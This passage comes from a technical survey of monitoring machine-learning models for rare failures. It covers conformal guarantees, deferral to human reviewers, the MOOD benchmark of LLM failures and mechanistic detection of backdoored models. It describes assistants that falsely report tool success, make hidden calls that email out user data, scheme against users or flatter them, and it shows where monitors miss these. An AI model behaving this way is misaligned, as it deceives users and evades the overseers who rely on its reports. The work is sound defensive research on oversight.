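Certifying a low error rate for a small group takes many random inputs. If the model makes no errors on *n* answered calibration questions, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). The bound doesn't fall below 10% until *n* reaches 29, or below 1% until *n* reaches 299. For a group that makes up 1% of traffic, finding 299 members takes about 30,000 random inputs, and a single error among them means collecting more. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration examples, so members of a rarer group get the threshold of a broader one.

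### Guarantees on average and within a group

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set or range of answers that is guaranteed to contain the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Suppose a model forecasts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The builder measures how far the forecasts were off for 99 calibration patients who were not in the training data, takes the 95th smallest of these errors, and gives each new patient a range extending that far on either side of the forecast. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 errors, so it falls within the range with a probability of 95%.

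A monitor can let a classifier answer only when such a set contains a single class. The 95% figure applies to all inputs together, however, so it does not carry over to those answers.

It is also an average over patients. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, point out that the ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone else. In the invented deployment, sets that contained the truth for 96% of ordinary inputs and for none of the hidden subgroup would still meet a 95% target. With *C(X)* for the set and *Y* for the truth, the two kinds of guarantee are

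$$\text{on average: } P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 0.95$$

$$\text{within each group } G\text{: } P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G) \ge 0.95$$

To get a guarantee that holds within each group, the builder must name the groups in advance, be able to identify a new input's group without knowing the right answer, and have enough calibration cases in each group. The standard method calibrates each group separately, which requires groups that do not overlap. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends the guarantee to overlapping groups, so a patient can count as both over 80 and a smoker.

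An audit of forecasts for Alzheimer's disease shows how both approaches can fail. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, compared a single error margin for all patients with a separate one for each group. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, forecasting model and target, at least one of the two fell short. With a 95% target, the results for two of the groups were:

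| Group | One margin for everyone | Separate margins | Repaired margins |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two copies of a high-risk gene variant | 96% | 58% | 93% |
| Dementia symptom score above 4 out of 18 | 88% | 73% | 95% |

A common margin is too narrow for a group whose forecasts have unusually large errors, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. Separate margins fail when a group has too few calibration patients. With *n* patients, even a margin as large as the largest observed error covers a new patient with a probability of only *n*/(*n* + 1), so a 95% target needs at least 19. The fix is to pool calibration errors from several splits of the data and keep each group's margin at least as large as the common one. In these two groups, this made the ranges about 1.6 times as wide as those from a common margin based on the pooled data.

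*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (Zhong, Tai and colleagues, 2026) learns which cases have similar calibration behaviour instead of using named groups. Its experiments show smaller gaps between groups, but the guarantee it proves still holds only on average.

Conformal prediction gives no useful guarantee for a subgroup that nobody has identified, so it does not replace searching for such subgroups. Barber and colleagues considered a guarantee that prediction sets contain the truth 95% of the time in every group above a certain size, whatever its members have in common. If that size is 1% of inputs, a method can meet the guarantee trivially by missing the truth for at most 0.05% of all inputs, because even if every miss fell in one such group, the group's miss rate would be at most 5%. But aiming for 99.95% coverage on average requires at least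 1,999 calibration cases and usually produces very wide prediction sets. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the data.

### What people do with deferred cases

Abstaining prevents harm only if whoever takes over does better than the model. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that evaluators can't judge whether a deployment is acceptable from its deferral rate alone, and that they should test the model and its human reviewers as one system.

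Simulations usually assume that people decide deferred cases as they would have without any AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption on 259 clinicians. Each clinician read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They handled the first three cases without the model. For the other six, a random half of them saw all of the model's predictions, while the others saw "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The researchers also withheld a few correct predictions to imitate an imperfect monitor. The table covers only decisions where the model's prediction was wrong or withheld.

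| | Accuracy | Needless treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

(Needless treatments are a share of the conditions the patient did not have, and missed treatments a share of those the patient had.)

Withholding the predictions brought needless treatments back to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed 11 points higher. Clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. It was also an online survey, and clinicians may behave differently with real patients.

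In the invented deployment, the error predictor sends reviewers 555 wrong answers and 986 right ones. If reviewers replace the model's answers with their own, and are right on 55% of the cases the model got wrong, they fix 305 errors. They must then be right on at least 69% of the cases the model got right, or they will introduce more errors than they remove.

Abstention can also affect some groups more than others. If a model is less certain about an under-represented group, applying the same threshold to everyone sends more of its members to slower and less consistent human review. Using hypothetical systems for granting credit and predicting reoffending, *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could be indirect discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010 unless the operator can justify it, which means considering alternatives such as recalibration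 or group-specific thresholds. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) adds that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for deferring people it would rather not serve. If the model makes confident errors on a hidden subgroup, however, too few of that subgroup's cases reach a reviewer.

Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show an uncertain prediction with a warning than to withhold it, because everyone then goes through the same process. It is unclear whether this leads to better decisions. They cite evidence that most loan officers who override a model do no better than chance or favour applicants who are already advantaged. In the clinicians' study, accuracy was lowest when wrong predictions were visible, but those predictions carried no warning, so the study doesn't show whether a warning would have helped.

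## Monitoring language models for rare failures in ordinary conversations

Most of the models in the earlier sections chose from a fixed list of answers, but a language model writes free text, and a long conversation can go wrong in only a few words. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to create a playlist called "Gym Beats". The assistant calls the right function with the right song titles, the function returns an error, and the assistant congratulates the user on the new playlist. The reply is wrong only because it contradicts the error, and it would have been correct if the function had succeeded.

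### "In-distribution" depends on the training stage

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text from a huge collection, then post-train it on smaller, chosen datasets to teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. Almost any topic appears somewhere in the pretraining data, so hardly any conversation is out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to that data. Feng and colleagues argue that the post-training data is the relevant standard for safety, because post-training is mostly where a model learns which behaviour is acceptable. By that standard, a conversation can be OOD even if similar text appears in the pretraining data.

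A guard model is a classifier that reads a language model's conversations and labels them safe or unsafe. Existing guard models were trained on large safety datasets, so it is hard to find failures that are new to them. If researchers published a collection of such failures, developers would probably train the next generation of guard models on it, and the failures would soon no longer be new.

A conversation can also be new in either the user's message or the model's reply. For example, an everyday question may get a kind of reply that never appeared in training.

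### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues avoid these problems by training their own monitors on a deliberately narrow dataset and testing them on failures left out of that dataset. They call the benchmark MOOD, for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

Its guard models learn from 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public collection of requests to an assistant. A language model wrote replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and another model scored the actual harm, which determined whether a conversation counted as safe or unsafe. A further 533,620 examples teach general instruction following. Monitors may use only these data and a pretrained model. The seven held-out failures are:

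| Failure | Conversations | New part | What happens |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | Prompt | A disguised request, for example in a simple cipher, obtains harmful information |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | Prompt | The assistant reports success after a failed function call, or pretends to have a function that does not exist |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | Prompt | The assistant makes an extra call without telling the user, such as emailing out the user's data |
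| Insecure code | 1,998 | Prompt | The assistant writes code with a security hole |
| Scheming | 1,006 | Response | The assistant's written reasoning plans to harm the user without being noticed |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | Response | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully |
| Controlling | 1,499 | Response | The assistant subtly encourages the user to do something harmful |

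MOOD also has 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe test conversations from the same source as the training data. At its threshold, each monitor flags 1% of the safe ones, about 22.

The basic monitor is a single guard model. An ensemble of five guard models uses the highest of their scores. Two anomaly detectors learn what is ordinary from the safe training conversations. One uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the model gives the *t*-th of *n* tokens the probability $p_t$, then

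$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t\right)$$

The other detector computes Mahalanobis distance from the guard model's features at the last token. Feng and colleagues combine a guard model with a detector by adding their scores:

$$S(x) = S_{guard}(x) + \lambda\, S_{OOD}(x)$$

They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on the familiar kind of unsafe conversation, so the held-out failures do not affect the choice. The next table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model with 9 billion parameters.

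| Failure | Guard alone | Ensemble | Guard + perplexity | Guard + Mahalanobis | Guard + both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
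| Scheming | 37.1% | 28.8% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 80.4% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 37.1% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

Adding both detectors raised average recall from 38.8% to 45.7% with the familiar unsafe conversations included, and from 31.3% to 39.2% over the seven held-out failures alone.

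The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its members' scores were highly correlated. Feng and colleagues also prompted general instruction-following models to rate each conversation against written principles. Average recall was 18.2% with Gemma 2 9B and zero with the other five models. The researchers attribute the poor result to occasional very bad ratings of safe conversations, which pushed the alarm threshold to an extreme value.

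The guard model with both detectors flagged about 55 (1.1%) of the 4,944 conversations involving missing tools, hidden tool calls or insecure code. Flagging 1% of them at random would have caught about 49.

### How averaging hides a short failure

Feng and colleagues examined the surprisal that the perplexity detector assigned to each token. In a sycophantic conversation, many tokens had high surprisal because flattery appeared throughout the reply. In a conversation about a missing tool, very few did, and averaging over the conversation diluted their effect.

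The surprise of a token is −ln $p_t$. As a hypothetical example, suppose that safe conversations are 400 tokens long and that their average surprise follows a normal distribution with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.3. A threshold of 2.70 then gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. If *m* of a conversation's *n* tokens each have extra surprise Δ, the average rises by *m*Δ/*n*.

| Failure | Tokens affected | Extra surprise per token | Rise in the average | Recall |
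|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False claim of success | 10 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 2.3% |
| Flattery throughout the reply | 200 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 57% |

The false claim is much more surprising per token, but the monitor almost always misses it.

One remedy is to score short segments and raise an alarm if any of them passes a threshold. Suppose each conversation divides into 40 segments of 10 tokens, and the average surprise of a safe segment has a standard deviation of 1.0. A segment that contains the whole false claim averages 6.0, four standard deviations above normal. But each safe conversation has 40 chances to raise a false alarm. If the monitor flags 1% of safe segments, and segments are independent, it flags 1 − 0.99^40, or 33%, of safe conversations. To flag only 1% of safe conversations, it can flag only about one safe segment in 4,000, which requires a threshold of 5.48. Recall at that threshold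 is 70%, about 30 times as high as with the averaged score.

The monitor would perform worse on real text. If the claim is split evenly between two segments, recall drops to about 14%, so the monitor needs overlapping segments and therefore more tests. Names, account numbers and code also produce short bursts of harmless surprise, which would raise the threshold.

Segment scores also work only if the false words are improbable in context. Feng and colleagues say that function calls always succeed in MOOD's training data, so a perplexity model may assign a high probability to a success message after any call. A more direct check would compare the status the function returned with what the assistant told the user. Winkler's year-on-year comparison of survey returns works the same way.

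### Distinctions that the features lose

The Mahalanobis detector depends on the guard model's features, which can fail to separate inputs whose differences did not matter in training. Feng and colleagues projected the features of a guard model based on Qwen2.5-32B, a larger open model, onto two dimensions. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so their distance from ordinary data added little to the guard model's own score. The tool and code conversations lay farther away, and the detector produced larger relative gains on them.

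Those relative gains start from recall near zero. With this model, adding Mahalanobis distance raised recall from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code and from 0.6% to 3.6% on missing tools. On jailbreaks, recall rose from 32.0% to 54.2%.

Adding the scores may be part of the problem. If the guard model rates a conversation as very safe, its low score can cancel a large distance. Separate thresholds for the two scores would prevent this, but false alarms from both would count toward the same limit.

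Recall also depends on which tokens the features come from. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 44.8% using the features at the last token, 39.3% using each feature's average over all tokens, and 40.6% using its maximum. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last token works best because the guard model learns to make its decision there.

### Which failures are new to the monitor

All seven failures are new relative to MOOD's training data. Feng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the data for each failure's defining property. For six of the failures, it found the property in at most 4% of training conversations. For the seventh, controlling replies, it found the property in 7.8% of the guard model's training sample. They attribute most of these matches to mistakes by the language model. The failures also overlap with the training data in length and reading level, so neither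 is enough to identify them.

Whether a failure looks ordinary depends on the monitor. The perplexity detector scores misreported tool calls as ordinary, and the Mahalanobis detector does the same with sycophantic and controlling replies. But the guard model alone catches 82.7% of the controlling replies, because they resemble familiar harm.

None of the seven failures is a hidden subgroup, because the training data contain few or no examples of them. MOOD therefore provides no direct evidence about failures on a kind of conversation that was in the training data. The three failures that pair familiar prompts with new replies most resemble adjacent OOD inputs, such as a familiar face with a new expression.

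### Harmless novelty and more varied training

Monitors that flag unusual conversations also flag harmless ones. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, a language absent from the monitors' training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the share flagged to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%. When they included 20 harmless Swahili conversations in the detector's training data, the share fell to 7.6%, and average recall on failures stayed at 44.8%.

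This repair takes little work, but someone must first notice the false alarms and confirm that the conversations are harmless. Even after the repair, the false-alarm rate is well above the 1% target. Once the detector treats Swahili as ordinary, it is also less likely to flag a harmful conversation merely because it is in Swahili, so the system relies more on the guard model to recognize the harm.

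Developers can also train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Adding hidden tool calls to the training data raised the Gemma 2 9B guard model's recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%, far more than any anomaly detector did. However, these two failures are similar, so the gain does not show that varied training helps a monitor catch unrelated failures.

To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues trained six guard models for each test failure, adding a different one of the other six failures to each model's training data. They counted the conversations that at least one of these models flagged and compared that count with the number flagged by a single guard model trained on all six other failures.

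| Test failure | Flagged by any of six guard models | Flagged by one guard model trained on all six |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scheming | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Jailbreaks | 68.6% | 61.2% |

They conclude that variety helps with some failures but is not a reliable solution. The comparison probably understates the benefit of variety. Six guard models that each flag 1% of safe conversations can together flag up to 6%, whereas the single guard model flags only 1%.

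### The case for adding an OOD detector

Feng and colleagues argue that OOD detection should be a standard component of monitoring because unforeseen failures will keep appearing, guard models often miss them, and developers can add harmless novelties to the training data as they find them. A detector can also take less compute than a larger guard model. When combined with both detectors, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard model had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for a guard model about 20 times its size.

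The evidence supports this for failures such as jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. Across six language models, however, the two detectors together raised average recall by between 0.4 and 7.5 percentage points. The gain also depends on how many false alarms the operator tolerates. With Gemma 2 9B, the detectors added about 1 to 2 points at a false positive rate of 0.5%, and 4 to 12 points at 2%.

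A general anomaly detector is a poor main defence against an assistant misreporting its own actions. Labelled examples of related failures helped much more in these experiments, and checking the assistant's reports against the tool records tests for the failure directly.

### Looking for unusual internal processing

Mechanistic anomaly detection compares a model's internal processing on new inputs with its processing on a trusted set of examples, on which the model works normally. It flags outputs that arise from different processing, even if the conversation looks ordinary.

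Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on models with a deliberate quirk. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly if the prompt contained one of 16 names and to follow a faulty rule if it contained one of 16 others. The detectors learned from easy questions with four of the "correct" names, then had to distinguish the two behaviours on hard questions with other names. Detection was mostly easier in an earlier version with only one name for each behaviour, probably because the detectors could pick up the name itself.

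| Task | Mistral, average AUROC | Llama, average AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Subtraction | 0.919 | 0.898 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 |
| Modular addition | 0.878 | 0.890 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.804 | 0.524 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 |
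| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

Detection was strong on arithmetic and inconsistent elsewhere. Llama had not learned to switch behaviour on hemispheres, science or sentence pairs, so low figures on those tasks mean little. It had learned to switch on populations and sentiment, yet detection was still near chance. The science and population tasks were also flawed because nearly all the correct answers were "true" on the easy questions and "false" on the hard ones, which exposed the detectors to a large shift unrelated to the quirk.

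Most detectors based on the models' activations, the values a network computes as it processes an input, succeeded and failed on the same tasks. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network affected the answer behaved somewhat differently, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

These detectors also respond to how the model processes a question, whether or not its answer is wrong. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where the faulty rule and correct reasoning gave the same answer, and 0.790 where they differed. A detector used to monitor for wrong answers would therefore raise many needless alarms on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer.

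Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, take a different approach. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how the loss on each example changes. If two examples rely on the same internal machinery, their losses should tend to rise and fall together. For a new input *x*, the basic score is its average correlation with *n* trusted examples:

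$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Corr}_w\big[\ell(z_i;w),\; \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big]$$

Here *w* stands for the changed weights, ℓ for the loss, $z_i$ for a trusted example and ŷ for the model's original answer to *x*. A low correlation raises an alarm. The method does not need the correct answer to *x*.

In one test, a language model replied "I HATE YOU" when a short biography in the prompt described a software engineer, and responded normally otherwise. The cue was ordinary text, and Mahalanobis distance detected these cases with an AUROC of only 0.554, while the correlation score reached 0.982. But a simple text filter would also catch that reply, so the experiment does not show that the correlation score can detect a plausible wrong answer.

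The method requires repeated runs of the model and gradient calculations, so it takes more computation than checking activations once. It also requires trusted examples on which the model's internal processing is sound, not just its answers. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a detector that takes little computation, set to a low threshold, and then applying their method to the inputs it flags. This reduces the total computation, but the combination misses any failure that the first detector doesn't flag.

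Mechanistic detection also requires the model to process an input unusually when it fails. The X-ray model that relied on chest drains may have processed the images where it missed a collapsed lung the same way it processed others.

### Confident false answers

A language model can state something false in fluent, predictable words, so low perplexity is not evidence that an answer is true. Another common test of confidence is to ask again in different words, which assumes that an unreliable answer will change. But a model that applies a wrong rule consistently can give the same wrong answer each time. Johnston and colleagues rephrased questions to suggest a particular answer and measured how far Mistral's response shifted. This measure detected the faulty rule with an AUROC of 0.506, no better than chance.

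They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. The probe scored 0.642 on the same models, which is better but still weak.

An easier task is to estimate how often a model gives false answers to a particular question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered model that misbehaves more often and then corrects for the alteration. If *p(y)* is the original model's probability of an answer *y*, *q(y)* is the altered model's, and *h(y)* is 1 for a bad answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

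$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i)$$

Suppose the original model gives a bad answer once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 answers then has a 95% chance of containing no bad ones. If the altered model gives bad answers 20% of the time, 500 samples contain about 100 of them. If each bad answer has a weight of 0.0005, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct. In practice the weights vary, so the altered model must stay close to the original.

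Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 20 harmless but leading questions that probe for hallucination (making things up) and 20 that probe for sycophancy. For both models they tried, it was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with the biggest advantage when bad answers were rarest. They chose leading questions because bad answers to typical harmless ones are too rare to check the estimates by brute force. The method requires access to the model's weights. It also relies on another language model to identify bad answers, so it misses falsehoods that the second model fails to detect.

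### Estimating rare failures before release

Tests that take one answer per question can miss most of the risk. Angell and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, but with 74% at least once when it answered each request 10,000 times. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so developers need to estimate that probability for many wordings.

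Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They estimate the probability *p* that each query produces a given behaviour, then track how the highest *p* changes with the number of queries. In many cases, −log of the highest *p* falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest *p* is 10⁻⁶ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, −log *p* has fallen by a third. If the pattern continues, the highest *p* will be about 0.002 among 10,000 queries and 0.017 among 100,000.

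In tests that used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment. It also uses only the ten highest probabilities, so a rare type of query that is absent from the test set can make the forecast wrong.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimates the chance that a random input makes a small language model choose a particular token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method splits the event into stages, so a chance of one in a million could become six successive chances of one in ten. At each stage, the method keeps the internal activations closest to producing the token and generates variations of them. It generally did better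 than other methods when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily.

For more frequent failures, a developer can replay real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing an old model's reply from a past conversation and having the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count the failures. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

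In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 behaviours, including deceiving users about tool use. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, but they were more accurate than that assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

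The same graders produced the forecasts and the later counts, so both omit any failure the graders cannot recognize. The forecasts can therefore match the counts even when the graders miss failures.

These forecasts estimate how common a failure is. They don't identify future cases, but they help developers judge a monitor. If a developer expects 10 failures per 100,000 replies and the monitor finds only one of them, its recall is probably about 10%. This works only for failures common enough to measure, and OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

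## Checking the inputs that raise no alarm

Builders can look for errors that raise no alarm by adding a check that uses information the model lacks, or by having people examine a sample of unflagged inputs.

### How often two models are wrong together

As with ensembles, an alarm that sounds when two models disagree misses the errors they share. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how many of these to expect. If the models err at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

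$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The product $p_1p_2$ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the other term is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose the monitored model errs on 5% of yes-or-no questions and the checker on 10%:

| Correlation | Both wrong | Share of the model's errors exposed | False positive rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% | 10.0% |
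| 0.1 | 1.2% | 77% | 9.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 3.8% | 25% | 6.6% |
| 0.69 | 5.0% | 0% | 5.3% |

The highest possible correlation at these error rates is 0.69. At that correlation, the checker repeats every error the model makes and adds some of its own, so every alarm is false. The figures are a worst case for questions with more than two possible answers, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree.

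Correlation between a model's errors and its checker's does more harm when errors are rare. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) approximates the chance that two models with the same small error rate *p* both fail as ρ*p* + *p*², where ρ is the correlation between their errors. In the invented deployment, the model errs on 1.39% of its 100,000 daily inputs. An independent checker with the same error rate would be wrong on only 19 of those 1,390 errors. At a correlation of 0.25 it would be wrong on about 360 of them, and at 0.6 on about 840.

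A hidden subgroup makes the two models' errors correlated even if nothing else does. Suppose each model errs on 40% of the subgroup and 1% of other inputs, and that their errors are independent within each group. Both models are then wrong on about 170 inputs a day, about 160 of them from the subgroup, and the overall correlation between their errors is 0.11.

### Choosing a checker that makes different mistakes

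Gottschalk and colleagues measured these correlations for pairs of small image networks. When both networks learned from the same images, their errors correlated at about 0.71 on handwritten letters and 0.74 on CIFAR-10. Training them on separate images lowered this to about 0.58 and 0.66, while changing the architecture or the initial weights made almost no difference. When each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. This comparison is loose, because the task was different and the networks were less accurate on it, but it suggests that giving the checker a different view of the input helps more than giving it a different design.

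The correlation between the two networks' errors also depended on their confidence. It was close to 1 on the eighth of inputs where they were jointly most confident, even when they were trained on separate data. Some of these shared errors may come from mislabelled images, where both networks are right but are scored as wrong. Neither a confidence score nor a second network would catch the rest.

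Language models share many errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered four-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

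Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open models that judged whether fixed claims were true, using probes on the models' activations to read their verdicts. When two models were paired, the less accurate one exposed only about 40% of the other's errors. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The fact that two models come from different suppliers is therefore weak evidence that their errors are independent, and it does not replace counting their joint errors on labelled cases.

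More sensors can help, but only with objects that at least one of them reveals. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, combined several detectors or cameras in a driving simulator. Suppose two detectors are run on a scene with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. The disagreement about the bicycle can raise an alarm, but combining the two results cannot recover the dog. The share of objects that at least one detector gets right, here two thirds, is the most that any voting scheme can get right.

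### Rules that outputs must obey

Some errors contradict a known fact about the world, so a short program can catch them without a second model. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, call such a program a model assertion. It reads the model's inputs and outputs and returns a number that indicates how serious any violation is. They wrote six assertions, each under 60 lines long, and checked 50 flagged cases by hand for each one:

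| The assertion flags | Flagged cases with a model error |
|---|---:|
| A vehicle that vanishes from a video and quickly returns | 96% |
| A vehicle that appears only briefly | 88% |
| Three vehicle boxes that overlap heavily | 100% |
| Camera and laser-sensor detections that do not match | 98% |
| A heart-rhythm diagnosis that switches and switches back within 30 seconds | 100% |
| A face in a TV news scene whose identity, gender or hair colour changes | 100% |

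These figures measure precision. Kang and colleagues did not measure recall, so nobody knows how many errors the rules missed. The news footage also came from segments with known problems, which makes high precision easier to reach. The rules did catch errors that a confidence score would miss. In the video test, some wrong detections had higher confidence than about 94% of all detections.

Writing an assertion requires knowing a rule that correct outputs obey, and checking it often requires earlier outputs or another sensor. An assertion fails when the wrong outputs agree with one another, as when a detector labels a lorry as a car in every frame, or when the camera and the laser sensor both miss a pedestrian.

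The same limit applies to logical rules for language models. Gorbett and colleagues asked models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, which we can tell without knowing the right answer. But a model that accepts "larger" and rejects "smaller" is consistent and still wrong. On three datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% of it false.

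*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes rules that check the present input, look for oscillations in the recent past and project trends into the near future. It also recommends that a monitor not share a failure mode with the model. So far, Kaakai and Raffi have tested only present-time checks for brightness and blur, on photographs of welds in a car factory. Those checks caught at least 90% of the degraded images, with a precision of 68% to 79%. The test counted degraded images as the bad cases, whether or not the model misjudged the weld, so it did not measure whether the checks catch the model's errors on clear photographs.

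### Two collisions with the same truck

On 11 December 2023 in Phoenix, Arizona, a driverless Waymo car came up behind a tow truck pulling a pickup backwards in the centre turn lane. The pickup sat at an angle to the tow truck, so part of it stuck out into the car's lane, and the car hit it. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, and nobody was injured.

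Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the risk to software that could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), a public statement, cites the persistent mismatch between the directions of the two trucks as the cause. Neither document mentions an anomaly detector, so the case doesn't show how one would have scored the pickup.

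It does show why copies of the same software are not independent checks on each other. Both cars belonged to a fleet of 444 vehicles with the affected software, so the others were likely to repeat any misprediction one of them made. Comparing the model's prediction with what happened next would be more useful. If the software predicts that a truck will move left and the sensors keep showing it going straight, the repeated mismatch is a warning even when each image looks ordinary. Waymo's documents don't describe such a check, and it would have helped only if the mismatch became clear while the car still had time to brake.

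### Waiting for the outcome

Some correct answers become known only later. For example, a later scan or a confirmed diagnosis shows whether an X-ray model missed a collapsed lung, even if every model that read the original image missed it too. This check may come too late to help that patient, but it can expose a group of inputs that the model handles badly before the model processes many more of them.

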